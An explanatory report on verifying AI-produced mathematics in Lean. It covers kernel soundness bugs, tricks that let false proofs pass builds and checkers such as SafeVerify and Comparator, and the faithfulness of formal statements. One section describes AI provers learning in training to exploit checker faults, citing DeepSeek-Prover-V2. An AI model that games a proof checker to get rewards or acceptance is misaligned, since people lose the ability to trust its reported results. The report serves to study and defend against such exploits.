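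There is less evidence about who confirmed the faults. Nie and colleagues credit "human experts" without naming them. When OSVerify found mistakes in papers already published or submitted to journals, the authors revised their work, which is stronger confirmation. The account of the 11 preprints omits how many objections the experts dismissed, which a mathematician would need to know before spending days on a list of reported errors. It also can't show how many faults OSVerify missed, because that would require a complete list of the errors in each paper.

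## Having a formal proof checked by machine

All the reviews described so far depend on a language model's judgment, even when a second model has to confirm each fault. A proof assistant applies fixed rules instead. The examples here use Lean, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

### What happens to a Lean file

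This theorem states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and a proof h that both hold, and it ends with the claim, q ∧ p. The other three lines are the proof script. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller ones, q and p, and the last two lines prove them with the right and left halves of h.

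Lean runs the script and assembles a proof term:

```
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The kernel works out what the term proves and compares that with the statement, without reading the script. Since `h` proves "p and q", `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p. The rule `And.intro` turns a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B", so the whole term proves "q and p", which matches the statement. If a faulty tactic had put the halves in the wrong order, the term would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it.

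The kernel has to do more than this to check real proofs. It must determine whether two expressions count as the same, as 2 + 2 and 4 do. When a file defines a new kind of object, the kernel also generates the rules for reasoning about it, such as the principle of induction for the natural numbers. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists both tasks among the kernel's core functions, along with optional shortcuts for arithmetic. All of these are much harder to program correctly than the comparison above, and most of the kernel bugs of 2026 were in code of this kind.

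### Holes and axioms

An author who can't yet prove a step can write `sorry` in its place. Replacing `exact h.left` with `sorry` leaves half of the theorem unproved, but the file still compiles, with a warning. The author can therefore outline a long proof first and prove the missing steps later.

When a proof has a hole marked `sorry`, Lean assumes the missing claim as an axiom. A later theorem can use `swap_and` without containing the word `sorry` itself, and the editor will put two blue check marks beside it, the usual sign of a finished proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier results, so it reveals the hole.

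The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* accepts three axioms as standard:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal, so one can replace the other.
- `Classical.choice`: if a collection has at least one member, a proof may pick one without a rule for finding it.
- `Quot.sound`: when a construction groups related objects together, they become equal. For example, 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.

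The theorem `swap_and` uses none of them. If the list contains `sorryAx`, the proof or a result it relies on is unfinished. Any other name means the theorem depends on an extra assumption, which could be false.

### Why a clean build is weak evidence

A successful build is fairly good evidence that a proof is correct when a careful person wrote the code and wants to know whether it works. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. An AI-generated proof may make the build succeed without proving the theorem, even if no harm was intended.

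A Lean project can build without errors even if it doesn't prove the theorem it claims to. The build may leave out the file with the main theorem, so the checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes a check for this. The code can also declare a convenient axiom or redefine a familiar symbol. Lean also lets users write programs that run during the build, and these can add a theorem to Lean's records without having the kernel check it.

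The security company Trail of Bits published a false Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that earned the blue check marks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) traces the flaw to a function that extracts part of a string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove that the result was empty by ordinary evaluation, and that it wasn't by running the compiled code. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the proof could use this one to derive Fermat's Last Theorem.

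The fault was not in the kernel. To save time, Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result through a special axiom. Anyone who printed the proof's axioms would have seen this one listed with the three standard ones, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

Listing the axioms doesn't catch every flaw. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with six small flawed files that all build successfully, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The axiom list exposes two of the six, and another fails when a tool runs the stored proof through the kernel again. The other three pass every automatic check, including one by a second kernel, because they change what the symbols mean.

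For AI-written code, then, a more careful procedure has four steps:

1. Build the code on an isolated machine.
2. List the axioms behind the main theorem.
3. Use a tool called Comparator to compare the theorem with a statement from a trusted file.
4. Check the proof again with at least one independent kernel.

Isolation matters because building a Lean project can run any program the author put in it. The program could delete files or alter the tools that will check the proof.

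### Compiling 13 million lines

Even the first step can take a lot of work. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had produced in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, about five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics. Hales compares it with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines.

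Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, to look at the code. He recounts in his post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he tried to compile it in a sandbox on his own machine and very quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

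So a mathematician with an ordinary computer can't repeat even the weakest check on this proof, and has to rely on somebody with a bigger machine. Independent kernels make the problem worse. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the current way of running them does not scale to projects of this size. He knows of one project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries with over a billion. He wants more compact files and checkers that recheck only what has changed.

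Some smaller projects also haven't been fully checked. Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release and reports that nobody has yet run the full set of tests on many of them, though he has no reason to expect failures. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

Comparator needs two files, a challenge and a solution. The user writes the challenge, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The other party, which may be an AI system, supplies the solution, which contains the same statement with a proof. Lean's developers built the tool for a series of AI mathematics competitions, where entrants have a reason to cheat.

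Comparator builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result in a simple format, according to its page in Reservoir, Lean's package index. It then compares the two statements and everything they depend on, checks the axioms, and runs the exported solution through the kernel. If every step succeeds, the user gets three guarantees.

| Guarantee | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The two statements match exactly, including every definition they use | An easier theorem under the same name, or a symbol with a changed meaning |
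| Every kernel the user selected accepts the proof | A theorem that a program added without sending it to the kernel |
| The proof uses only axioms the user permitted | Holes, invented axioms, and answers taken from compiled code |

The first guarantee depends on the challenge file stating the right theorem, which Comparator can't check. The user must also not have built the solution earlier on the same system, because the build could have altered the challenge. Someone following the four steps should therefore start the third on a clean machine.

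Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which makes them easy to cheat. Suppose the solver must supply a statement X and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when X does. The user hopes that X will be "true" or "false", but the solver can define X as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires an additional check of all such answers, possibly by a person.

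An older tool, SafeVerify, also compares a submission with a target file, runs it through the kernel again and checks its axioms, but it reads Lean's compiled files directly. In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) showed the risk of doing so with another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof contained a malformed number, an object in memory that Lean treated as a natural number although no valid Lean expression could have produced it. The kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory answers about the number's size. The proof passed SafeVerify, and its axiom list contained only `propext`.

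Comparator rejected the proof because exporting it turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, which removed the contradiction. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within six hours, but Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, argued in the same discussion that the number was a "red herring". In his view, an attacker could do something similar with any tool that loads compiled files without validating them, and the kernel can't guard against every corrupted object in its own memory.

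### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The official kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's statement of a contradiction, and reported the bug. A kernel that accepts a proof of `False` can be made to accept any theorem, so the problem was not specific to the Collatz conjecture. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, writes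 that the Lean team pushed a fix one hour after the report. A corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

It was a soundness bug, a fault in a kernel that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. This one involved definitions that refer to themselves inside another structure, such as a tree made up of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle the list, the kernel generates an auxiliary definition. If the original definition had a parameter that none of its parts used, the kernel dropped it from the auxiliary version and never checked what was in it. Kumar's proof had an invalid expression in such a parameter.

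Lean's normal front end would have caught the invalid expression, so the proof used a program to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls proposals to restrict such programs misguided, because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly. The kernel itself therefore has to reject invalid definitions from any source.

Comparator could not reject the invalid proof when it used only the official kernel. The proof had the right statement and used standard axioms, and the export preserved the invalid expression. Comparator then passed the proof to the kernel, which had the bug. This violated an assumption listed in Comparator's documentation, that the kernel is correct.

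Kumar's Collatz proof also passed a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust and which is the main independent kernel for Lean. Nanoda should have helped, because it did check the place that the official kernel skipped. But the week-old version that accepted the proof had an unrelated bug. It didn't verify the name of a structure's type when an expression took one component out of the structure, so it accepted the invalid expression in the proof.

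Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. An up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. The announcement of the Lean fix, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), therefore urges people who check untrusted proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

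### More bugs in the summer of 2026

The Collatz bug was one of several. On July 22, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (August 10, 2026) lists 12 changes to the kernel. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz one. Two of the five could get past Comparator unless the user had added an external kernel. Nanoda caught all the mistakes from Selsam's first search.

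More fixes followed on August 21, in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). One bug came from a shortcut meant to save time. The kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal, and if it had matched a with b and b with c, it concluded that a equals c. The kernel's equality test sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions, so with the shortcut its answer could depend on which comparisons came first. Other parts of the kernel relied on that answer being the same every time. An OpenAI agent used the bug to construct two different proofs of `False`, both of which Nanoda rejected.

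Another fix was to the software around the kernel. Lean counts the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make that count overflow. The kernel might then read memory that Lean had reused for something else, which was enough to prove `False`.

Other proof assistants have had similar trouble. In March 2026, a search with Claude turned up seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq.

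Only code that sent specially built definitions to the kernel could reach the Collatz bug and those from Selsam's first search. An ordinary mistake in an ordinary proof would be very unlikely to trigger one. The bugs matter mainly when a human or AI is under pressure to get a proof accepted by any means.

### Whether several kernels are enough

Models will probably keep finding kernel bugs. The usual reply is that a false proof has to get past every kernel that checks it, and programmers who work separately rarely make the same mistake. If each of three kernels had a 10% chance of containing a usable bug, and those chances were independent, there would be a 0.1% chance that all three had one.

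The Collatz proof is a partial counterexample because it combined two different bugs instead of relying on a shared one. An attacker therefore needs only one suitable bug in each kernel and a single proof that triggers them all. This is still harder than getting a false proof past one kernel, but a model can deliberately search for such a combination.

One of the August bugs is a more direct test, because the official kernel and nanoda shared it. Lean treats proofs differently from data: any two proofs of the same statement count as equal, so a proof must not give access to data that could tell them apart. Before allowing access, the kernel checks whether it is dealing with a proposition. When this check was inconclusive, the kernel treated the expression as not being a proposition instead of rejecting it, and so skipped the safeguard. Nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of `False`,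 although Bailey had written nanoda separately and in another language. Lean's developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, did not have the bug.

| Bug in the official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unused parameters (Collatz) | Not affected, but older versions had a different bug | Same bug |
| Remembered equalities | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
| Test for propositions | Same bug | Believed unaffected |
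| Overflowing memory count | Not affected | Runs on the same Lean software |

The table doesn't support treating the kernels as independent. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its code for such definitions was translated from the official kernel's. It is also written in Lean, so it depends on Lean's compiler and memory management. Adding kernels does help, since each bug that two kernels are known to have shared was apparently missing from the third, but the number of kernels matters less than how differently they were built.

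Lean's developers have since tried to rule out programming mistakes altogether. De Moura describes con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The proof shows that everything the kernel accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory, so the kernel can't accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The kernel checks all of Mathlib in only about 100 seconds on eight threads.

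This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But that would only cause a problem if the proof ran into a bug in the official kernel and con-leche contained a mistake that the false proof hid. Con-leche could also fail if Lean's compiler had a bug. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would then have to occur in both languages to cause a failure.

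Since version 4.35, a single Lean command can check a project with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people turned to con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November. If somebody finds a new bug in a kernel, anyone with enough computing power can run the same formal proof through the corrected kernel, which is an advantage over a referee's report.

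### Provers that learn to fool the checker

An AI prover can learn to exploit faults in a checker without being told to. In reinforcement learning, the prover earns the same reward for every proof the checker accepts, whether or not the proof is valid.

Suppose a theorem is so hard that only one attempt in 10,000 is a real proof, while one in 1,000 is a false proof that passes because of a fault in the checking. About 91% of the rewarded attempts will then be false proofs, and training will make the prover produce more like them. With the same fault rate on an easy theorem that the prover solves half the time, only about 0.2% of the rewarded attempts would be false. The problem is therefore worst on the hardest theorems, where people most want to know whether AI has succeeded. If the training set includes a false statement, every reward for proving it trains the prover to exploit faults.

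Something like this seems to have happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 2025. The smaller version solved 13 Putnam problems that a version almost a hundred times its size had missed, and its developers at first took this for a new skill. Lean users then found that such proofs relied on a bug in Lean 4.9.0, which could let an unfinished proof through without the usual warning. The kernel hadn't accepted a false theorem, but the training program had counted these proofs as valid because Lean gave no error message.

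Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody had asked it to, though he has seen publicity stunts that made it look that way. This is reassuring about agents that choose to cheat, but a prover in training can learn to exploit a bug without choosing to, because the reward reinforces whatever worked.

Strict checking is harder during training, because a prover may submit millions of attempts and a slow checker delays the whole process. The AI company Axiom offers a fast checker that trusts the Lean environment to behave correctly. In *verify proof*, Axiom warns that somebody creative enough can fool this checker, and recommends slower, isolated tools for untrusted code. A training program can use both kinds of tool, running the fast checker on every attempt and Comparator on a sample of the accepted proofs, especially proofs of theorems that had seemed out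 of reach.

Other researchers can do the same with published results. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes versions of the tool for rechecking proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, each matched to the version of Lean that the system used. PutnamBench, a public test of AI provers, has used SafeVerify on some of its leaderboard entries. Using the old version of Lean reproduces the original check, but it also keeps any kernel bugs that Lean's developers have since fixed. An important proof should also pass in a current version of Lean, even if somebody has to update the code first.

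## Checking that the formal statement says what was claimed

Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean like this:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, the Lean statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. It compiles, but it is false, as Kevin Buzzard points out on Xena. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's Last Theorem requires a, b and c to be positive.

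This mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had remembered to exclude zero but had restricted n to multiples of 4. Fermat proved the case n = 4, and the other multiples follow directly from it, so Lean would accept a fairly short proof of a weaker theorem named `FermatsLastTheorem`. Comparator would accept it too if the trusted file contained the same restriction.

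A formal statement is faithful if it means the same thing as the informal statement it represents. Faithfulness matters more now that AI does much of the translation from informal to formal statements, a task called autoformalization.

### Common mismatches

| Mismatch | What the author meant | What the formal version covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary value | (a − b) + b = a | Natural numbers, where Lean sets 2 − 3 to 0 | False |
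| Missing hypothesis | Every continuous function on [0, 1] has a maximum | Every function on [0, 1] | False |
| Contradictory hypotheses | A claim about x > 2 | Numbers with x > 2 and x < 1 | True of nothing, so any conclusion follows |
| Wrong quantifiers | One constant C is at least f(x) for every x | For every x, some constant is at least f(x) | Trivial: take C = f(x) |
| Weaker conclusion | There are infinitely many primes | There is a prime | Trivial |
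| Misleading definition | A claim about primes | Numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves | Includes 1 |

Definitions are the hardest part to check, because a theorem can look correct even when a definition it relies on is wrong. For example, one of Sonny's flawed demonstration files appears to show that 1 is prime.

Once Lean has accepted a proof and the checks in the previous section have ruled out tricks, the reader no longer needs to look for errors that make the formal statement false and can concentrate on ways it might be too easy to prove. In February 2026 Tao warned about errors of this kind, which let someone prove a claim on a technicality. He thought they were a particular risk when AI has written both the statement and the proof.

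A formal statement can differ from the paper's version without being wrong. The audit procedure in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) labels a Lean statement unfaithful if it has hypotheses that the paper lacks, changed quantifiers or a weaker conclusion. But it has a separate label for an added hypothesis that seems mathematically necessary, such as a condition that a variable is nonzero when the paper omits it.

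According to *Sage* (2026), which studies how to correct the meaning of formal statements, questions need more care to formalize than claims. "Prove that the minimum is 5" already contains a claim, but "Find the minimum" doesn't, so the translator has to either put the answer into the statement, which changes the task, or leave a blank for the solver to fill in.

### A wrong statement or a different proof

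A formalized paper can go wrong in two ways, which people often confuse. If the formal statement is not the claimed theorem, Lean has not verified the claim. If the statement is right but the formal proof differs from the written one, Lean has verified the theorem but not the written argument.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example of a formal proof that differs from the written proof it was meant to translate. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT-6 a bad proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT wrote a valid Lean proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's check confirms the theorem, but the written proof is still wrong.

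This happens because the model keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the code with the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the model can only succeed by replacing it.

Replacing an argument can also be sensible. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing proof. One part depended on technical results that would have taken a long time to formalize, so the team found a more direct argument for the same claim.

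In December 2026 OpenAI published two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said, roughly, that a smooth four-dimensional shape with the basic topology of a sphere must be the standard smooth sphere. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, reports that the Lean code covers the disproof that uses monopoles but not the one that uses Khovanov homology, a theory of knots and links. Morrison, who helped to develop the approach behind the second disproof, jokes that it may be "nonsense" and has started a project to formalize it. The conjecture is false even if the second disproof fails, but a mathematician who wants to use the Khovanov method elsewhere can't yet rely on Lean for it.

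### How often the code and the paper disagree

Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. It seems to Buzzard that the company released the papers while some formalizations were still incomplete. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. So far only the written proof supports the conjecture, though someone who sees the paper and the code together could easily assume that Lean has checked it.

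Other gaps are smaller. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, describes a counterexample to a conjecture of Kaplansky, consisting of a group and two elements a and b of an associated algebra with ab = 1 but ba ≠ 1. By an earlier theorem, such a group can't be sofic, which means roughly that finite permutations can't approximate it. The Lean statement doesn't include the conclusion that the group isn't sofic, so anyone who wants it has to combine the formal result with the published theorem.

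The 38 cases are the easiest to find. For the rest, somebody has to compare the formal statement with the original problem in detail. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Much of that work had still not been done in mid-November.

A group led by Martin Vechev at ETH Zurich also found inconsistencies in publications from OpenAI and Axiom and among 29 other AI-assisted proofs, according to Cole (2026) in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*. Some code misstated a paper's main theorem. In several other cases, the code used a different method from the paper, which does not invalidate the theorem. Cole gives no separate counts for the two kinds of mismatch, and describes Buzzard's 38 cases as the same problem although they are of the first, more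 serious kind. So the audits show that mismatches are widespread but not how many claims are unproved.

Vechev's group built HumanLean, a system that produces readable formalizations with the assumptions and cited results set out. Human reviewers found no mismatches in a test on nine papers. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true mismatch rate as high as 28%, by the calculation used earlier for QED's 17 proofs.

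De Moura told Cole that "mistakes in stating problems are serious", but was less concerned about a formal proof that takes a different route if the solution holds up. That seems right if the user only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but such a proof is less helpful to someone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas. De Moura also questioned whether another AI tool is the answer.

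Statements written by people have errors too. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, note that a team reported five more errors in miniF2F, a collection of formal contest problems used to compare AI provers, in April 2025, almost four years after miniF2F's release. Some earlier statements were impossible to prove. Such errors can last for years because failing to prove a false statement looks the same as failing to solve a hard problem. Yousefzadeh and Cao want every benchmark to include a formal proof of each statement, which would expose false statements but not ones that are too easy.

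### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, along with Lean code. The proof uses an external force acting on the fluid.

Bastounis and colleagues charge that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Their simplest example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. It concerns functions on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined, and an operation N that takes the derivative in one fixed direction. Undoing N costs some smoothness, and the two versions disagree about how much:

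- Paper: the first m + 4 derivatives of F control the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F.
- Lean: the first m + 5 derivatives of F control the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F.

The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about F. The difference comes from how each proof sums the waves that make up F. For a wave with frequency k = (k₁, k₂), the paper's argument leaves a term of size 1/(1 + |k|)³, and the Lean argument leaves one of size 1/(1 + |k₁| + |k₂|)⁴. Both sums are finite because any power above 2 is enough in two dimensions. So the paper's short argument for its stronger estimate looks sound, but Lean hasn't checked it.

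Their other main example is a bound on the effect of pressure when comparing two solutions. In the paper, the bound depends on the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities. In Lean, it also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place. The extra term appears because the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about certain operators instead of the theorem about them that the paper cites.

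This complaint is about a written argument that has not been checked. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalizing the "results" in its papers. That is fair for the main theorem but not for Lemma 8.6, because the code proves only a weaker version of the lemma's estimate. Bastounis and colleagues also expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, but they have made only a preliminary examination of it.

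A separate dispute concerns the choice of problem. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, by Howlett, explains that OpenAI's proof meets option C of the official problem statement from 2000, which allows an external force. Most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no such force. Less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians showed that its method can't produce a blowup without an external force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that "the most important problem is unsolved."

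A formal statement can match option C perfectly, with neither kind of translation error, and still not answer the question specialists care about most. This reading is in the official rules, unlike Aletheia's trivial readings of Erdős problems.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 was a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. From any discrete group, mathematicians can build an object called its von Neumann algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group if the group is infinite and has two technical properties, ICC and property (T). A counterexample therefore requires two different groups with the same algebra, and at least one of the groups must meet these conditions.

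In September theHigherGeometer (2026) shared the abstract of a paper, posted on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, that calls the disproof "invalid". The critic reports tracing OpenAI's construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and finding "two independent paths to failure". The critic also reports formalizing both obstructions in Lean without gaps, and concludes that the conjecture is still open.

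This charge is more serious than the one about Navier–Stokes because it implies that OpenAI has not refuted the conjecture. Assuming Lean's kernel is sound, that could be true only if OpenAI's formal statement doesn't mean what OpenAI says it means. The critic's Lean proofs could have the same problem. Two Lean proofs can't contradict each other unless the kernel has a bug or one of them uses a bad axiom. If both compile properly, at least one side has misdescribed what its code proves, and readers can find out which by reading the definitions.

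Other evidence favors OpenAI. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives another counterexample to the conjecture, found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. The paper came out before the PhilArchive abstract circulated, so it isn't a reply to that abstract. Still, the conjecture could remain open only if Zhou's proof were wrong too.

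Zhou also explains that OpenAI's basic pair of groups differ because one contains an element of order four, which takes four applications to get back to the start, and the other doesn't. The two constructions aren't completely independent because they share a general method, but they use it differently. Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as having both required properties. MathWorld, an online reference work, also cites OpenAI's infinite family of groups as settling a related question. The disproof therefore looks secure.

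### Can any system translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their main example defines a number indirectly:

1. Take a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) with integer coefficients.
2. Let N be the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ.
3. Let r = 1/(N + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

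The identity in line 3 is school algebra, but it makes sense only if N exists. N does not exist for p = x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation. A faithful translator would have to stop there. But Lean's usual operation for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

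To avoid this, the translator has to know whether N exists. Even for a single n, deciding whether such an equation has a solution can be as hard as the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve in general. Deciding whether N exists adds another endless search, over all values of n, so when there are at least nine unknowns, even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not decide it. Each further layer of "for every" or "there exists" in a text can make the question harder, and there is no limit to how hard it can get. Bastounis and colleagues therefore call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

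This implies very little for ordinary papers, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every possible text. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, even though no program can decide this for all programs. Similarly, an author who writes "the smallest n such that" has usually shown that such an n exists, or can do so when asked.

A translator can also leave the question undecided and make the existence of N a separate claim to prove, reporting a gap if the paper has no proof. It could instead add "if N exists" as a hypothesis, provided it tells the reader, since this makes the theorem weaker than the author intended.

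The theorem shows that a trustworthy translator must sometimes answer "I can't tell". It does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code, where the paper's estimate was clear and the system proved a different one. The default value of 0 is a more practical warning, because Lean has many such conventions, including setting 1/0 to 0.

### How to check a statement

The following procedure works for a person, a model, or both together:

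1. Read the statement and every definition it uses, down to those in a trusted library.
2. Prove some simple consequences.
3. Test the definitions and hypotheses on known cases.
4. Translate the formal statement back into words and compare it with the original.
5. Ask for an independent translation and compare the two formal versions.

Trying to prove a theorem's known consequences from its formal statement helps find statements that are too weak. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, should immediately give 5³ + 6³ ≠ 7³ when n is set to 3. A version restricted to exponents that are multiples of 4 gives no information about cubes. The proof has to use the formal statement, because Lean could also prove this inequality by arithmetic (341 is not 343).

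Testing a formal statement on known cases can reveal that it is false or empty. Setting a, b and c to 0 reveals the error in Buzzard's example. A definition of "prime" should accept 2, 3 and 5 and reject 0, 1 and 4. The best test for a list of hypotheses is to find one object that satisfies them all. If nobody can find one, the hypotheses may contradict each other, in which case the theorem has no content.

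Replacing revealing names with neutral ones helps when a model translates a formal statement back into words. Given the name `FermatsLastTheorem`, a model may repeat the famous theorem instead of describing the code. The back-translation can also be wrong, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, so agreement with the original isn't conclusive.

A natural way to compare independent translations is to prove that each implies the other. This is informative only if the proof is short and really derives one version from the other, because any two true statements imply each other. For example, now that Lean has a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it can also prove that the theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. The comparison can also miss an error if both translators make the same mistake, such as forgetting about zero.

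Researchers have automated parts of this check. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) mentions the metrics BEq+, which compares a new formal statement with a reference version, and BPF, which tests a statement's consequences. It argues that a formalization project should also track every definition, lemma and theorem in the paper being formalized, so readers can see which ones the Lean code covers.

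Authors can make the comparison much easier. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table of the statements its Lean code proves and the form in which it proves them. The table lists the main theorem "as stated". Elsewhere the paper says that a definition requires graphs of degree at least 7 instead of 5, which is harmless because every random graph it uses has larger degree. It also identifies a lemma the formal proof didn't need. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each hypothesis of a Lean theorem to the matching assumption in the paper and marks those the paper leaves implicit. An author can then confirm the hypotheses one at a time without reading the Lean proof.

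### How well AI judges faithfulness

AI judges have often overestimated how accurate formal translations are. Yousefzadeh and Cao report that the best autoformalization model of early 2025 had a published accuracy of 97%, as judged by AI, but a Lean expert put it at 67%. If both figures describe the same translations, the AI accepted at least 30 of the 33 wrong translations in every 100.

Models have improved since then, but a larger project had similar trouble in the spring of 2026. Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It checked whether the translations were faithful, mostly with other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and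 found that the results Meta had proved were already in Mathlib.

*Paper2Lean* (2026), a more recent system, turned 20 papers on optimization into Lean projects. All 20 compiled with no holes, but the team still corrected them by hand before releasing the collection.

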